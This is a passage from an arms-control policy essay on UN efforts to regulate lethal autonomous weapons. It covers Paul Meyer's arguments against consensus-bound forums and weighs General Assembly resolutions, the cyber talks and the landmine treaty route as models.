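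The victory had modest practical effects. It led to consultations in New York in 2025, the first on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. But the Assembly authorised only two days of consultations, Arms Control Today reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt still welcomed the new venue. He wanted the Geneva group to move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible and saw the Assembly as a place to build momentum "in addition to this", so he was not proposing to abandon the CCW.

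A resolution of this kind does not bind states. Computer Weekly points out that only Security Council resolutions do, so Russia remained free to build autonomous weapons after the vote. To produce binding rules, the Assembly would have to pass another resolution convening a negotiation, and the negotiators would have to agree on a treaty text. A majority could carry both steps, but each government would then decide for itself whether to ratify the treaty.

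Majority voting does not guarantee a strong text either. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors UN disarmament meetings, accused France, the United Kingdom and the United States of "watering down and undermining" the 2024 resolution. None of them had a veto, but sponsors usually want a large vote and will compromise on wording to get one. After the 2025 consultations, Stop Killer Robots asked for a more ambitious resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Support stayed high, with 156 states voting for the 2025 resolution and 163 for the 2026 one, but treaty negotiations have not begun.

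### Meyer's case for leaving deadlocked forums

Meyer has argued for years, mostly about nuclear weapons, that states should bypass forums where a few governments can block everything. In *Nuclear disarmament* (2012), he complained that consensus gave the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and France a "de facto veto" over results they disliked.

Meyer argues most directly for using other forums in *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* (2021), about the Geneva body where he had been ambassador. He called moving its main subjects to forums without a veto an "escape route" for states that genuinely wanted progress. States could hold a negotiation authorised by the General Assembly, the route that produced the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, or a free-standing diplomatic conference, like those that banned anti-personnel landmines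 and cluster munitions. He thought states lacked the will to use these alternatives.

Meyer's main example of this is from his own time in Geneva. In 2005 Canada, Brazil, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden drafted an Assembly resolution that would have started work on four blocked subjects in new committees. Some powerful states then lobbied the Canadian government at a senior level. It told its delegation not to submit the draft, and the other five sponsors backed away. No government has a formal veto in the Assembly, but pressure on one government was enough to prevent a vote.

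Meyer used the phrase "new or re-tooled diplomatic vehicles" in a September 2024 article for Open Canada, which the website Pearls and Irritations republished as *The United Nations pact for the future*. He found the disarmament passages "underwhelming" in the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that UN leaders adopted that month. His main proposal was for the General Assembly to hold a special session on disarmament, its fourth and the first since 1988. He did not expect the session to be a panacea, but he hoped it would prompt states to modernise the UN's "rusting disarmament machinery" so that a few of them could no longer block the rest. Consensus "remains the ideal" for Meyer, but not when it means unanimity and lets a few governments sabotage progress indefinitely.

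The article does not mention LAWS or the CCW, and its examples are nearly all nuclear. Its complaint about consensus applies to the CCW too. But its proposed remedy would be a slow way to get rules on autonomous weapons, because states would have to hold the session, agree on reforms and then use the reformed machinery. They have not started preparing for the session, although a working group agreed on its objectives and agenda in 2017 and the Assembly has encouraged further consultations every year since. In *Dithering over Disarmament*, Meyer wrote that there was no evidence of these consultations and called the annual resolution a "cop-out".

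### The wider UN track on military AI

Some of the UN work that Meyer described in Hiroshima covers military AI in general. In the Pact for the Future, leaders agreed to keep assessing both the risks of military AI and its possible "opportunities". Meyer read the mention of both as an attempt to placate opponents and proponents. He still credited the Pact with giving the subject a "positive impulse", though he had judged its disarmament passages more harshly a year earlier. The General Assembly then adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which by his account essentially asked governments to share their views. He also listed the new scientific panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

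Meyer said it was "too early to predict" whether any of these would produce significant results for military AI. He could have been more sceptical about the panel and the Dialogue, since the Assembly limited both to non-military AI. UN members disagree even about civilian AI. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft on the subject by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected.

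In December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI, which proposed an informal exchange, and states and campaign groups met in Geneva for three days in June 2026. Arms Control Today called it the first such gathering under UN auspices. Participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Most participants agreed only that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states work out possible next steps for the Assembly to discuss that autumn.

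Seven months after the Hiroshima talk, Meyer's caution still looked right. The Assembly can hold a meeting over Russian objections, but it can't make the United States attend. Unlike the CCW talks, the broader track covers decision-support systems such as Maven. If governments ever negotiate over Meyer's own worry about commanders who depend on a machine's advice, they are more likely to do it there.

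### What the cyber talks suggest

Meyer knows cyber security best among the UN's efforts to make rules for new military technologies. The General Assembly took up the subject in 1998. States took 17 years to agree on 11 voluntary norms and another ten to agree on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026) describes the negotiations in *Global Cyber Security*. At first, groups of 15 to 20 government-nominated experts met behind closed doors. Later working groups were open to any UN member, and the last of them held eleven week-long sessions over four years. Its Singaporean chair, Burhan Gafoor, issued annual progress reports that built on one another, so much of the final agreement was already in place by July 2025. The Global Mechanism began work in March 2026, according to Vihul (2026) in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism*, and has since held a substantive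 plenary session.

A permanent forum would help negotiations on LAWS. The Geneva expert group works under mandates that expire, and its opponents can use each renewal as leverage. The Global Mechanism has a five-year cycle, with a review conference provisionally set for 2031, so delegates can spend less time arguing over whether to keep meeting. Meyer thought the mechanism's creation "should not be underestimated", though its effectiveness was unproven.

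But the cyber talks still needed consensus after they moved to the Assembly. The working group adopted its final report by consensus, and the Global Mechanism needs consensus to add new thematic groups. According to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, the final report was significantly watered down. Meyer found the haggling over words painful but valued the universal support it produced. States that moved the LAWS talks to the Assembly would have to decide early whether to vote on substance or seek consensus again.

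Campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots, a regular participant in the LAWS debate, might also lose access under rules like those of the cyber talks. There, states could veto the participation of companies and non-governmental organisations anonymously and without giving a reason. Canada and Chile, backed by 42 states, proposed that objections be written and public, and that a majority vote decide where consensus failed. They did not secure the voting rule, and states that object can now choose whether to disclose their reasons.

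Meyer writes that the norms have not stopped governments from placing malware in rivals' power grids and water systems. In *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New "Global Mechanism" at the UN* (2025), he blamed an "accountability deficit" and backed ICT4Peace's proposal for peer review, in which states would regularly assess whether others were keeping their commitments. The proposal is modeled on the UN Human Rights Council's periodic review. Meyer has not proposed this for LAWS, but something similar might work if militaries were willing to describe how they keep people in control of their weapons, which is a lot to ask.

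### The landmine route

States could also negotiate outside the UN's forums, as they did for landmines. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write a ban and return to Ottawa to sign it by the end of 1997. They settled the text in Oslo that September, and 122 states signed it in December. The negotiations went quickly because the governments that drafted the treaty had already accepted its aim, and those that wanted to keep their mines had no veto.

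Norway later led a similar effort on cluster munitions, the "Oslo Process", which ended in a treaty in 2008. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had this process in mind when he discussed the future of LAWS after the November 2026 conference. Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Rauf thought the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remained blocked. Whether they would start a similar process depended on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028, and on their political will to act if it produced little.

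Their willingness to negotiate elsewhere is hard to judge. The 42 states behind Brazil's 2025 statement offered to negotiate inside the CCW, but that offer does not commit them to negotiating anywhere else. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Those seven would be a natural core group for a separate treaty, if they wanted one. They do not include Canada, which led the effort to ban landmines.

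Meyer does not recommend a separate process outside the CCW for LAWS. In 2021 he cited the landmine and cluster munition treaties as models for the subjects stuck in the Conference on Disarmament, such as nuclear disarmament and weapons in space. He would probably regard a separate process on LAWS as legitimate if the CCW stayed blocked, but that is a guess based on his general position.

### A treaty without the main military powers

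One objection is that the United States, Russia and Israel would stay out of such a treaty. Supporters reply that it can set a norm that influences even states that don't join.

The landmine ban shows that a treaty without the major powers is vulnerable but can still influence them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A power that stays out can therefore weaken a treaty among its neighbours decades later. But members also destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and in 2014 the United States decided to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, although no treaty required it to. Later administrations dropped that policy and then restored it, so the norm had some, but limited,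 influence on Washington.

A norm against autonomous weapons would probably be weaker than the one against anti-personnel mines, because breaches would be harder to see. Anyone who digs up a mine can photograph it, but an autonomous drone may look like a piloted one. Major militaries also expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines, so they would lose more by giving it up.

Requiring the major powers to ratify a treaty can keep it from taking effect, as the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests shows. India blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament, so supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some, including China and the United States, still have not. A similar condition in a treaty on LAWS would let governments that could not block the text keep it from taking effect. Without the condition,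 the treaty could take effect sooner, but with the most important militaries missing.

The objection is right about the next few years, but a treaty could do more to limit the weapons' spread. Members could agree not to build, buy or export prohibited systems. A NATO country that joined would have to decide whether its troops could fight alongside American units that used them.

Meyer has taken seriously at least one treaty without the main powers, the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Meyer and Jaramillo (2021), in *Nuclear disarmament must be a priority for the next Canadian government*, urged Canada to observe the treaty's first meeting, a much smaller step than signing, and to help reconcile its supporters and opponents. In *A lost opportunity for 'pragmatic diplomacy'* (2023), Meyer criticised Ottawa for skipping a later meeting and said its excuse,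 that attending would violate its NATO obligations, was unconvincing.

Meyer cautions that the Council of Europe's AI treaty could "repel" states left out of a "closed shop negotiation". Similarly, if only states that already favoured a ban drafted rules on LAWS, Russia and others could dismiss the result as a treaty they had no part in writing. They would have less excuse to do so if the rules were negotiated under the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members could take part. However, the nuclear powers boycotted the talks on the nuclear ban, which were also open to all members.
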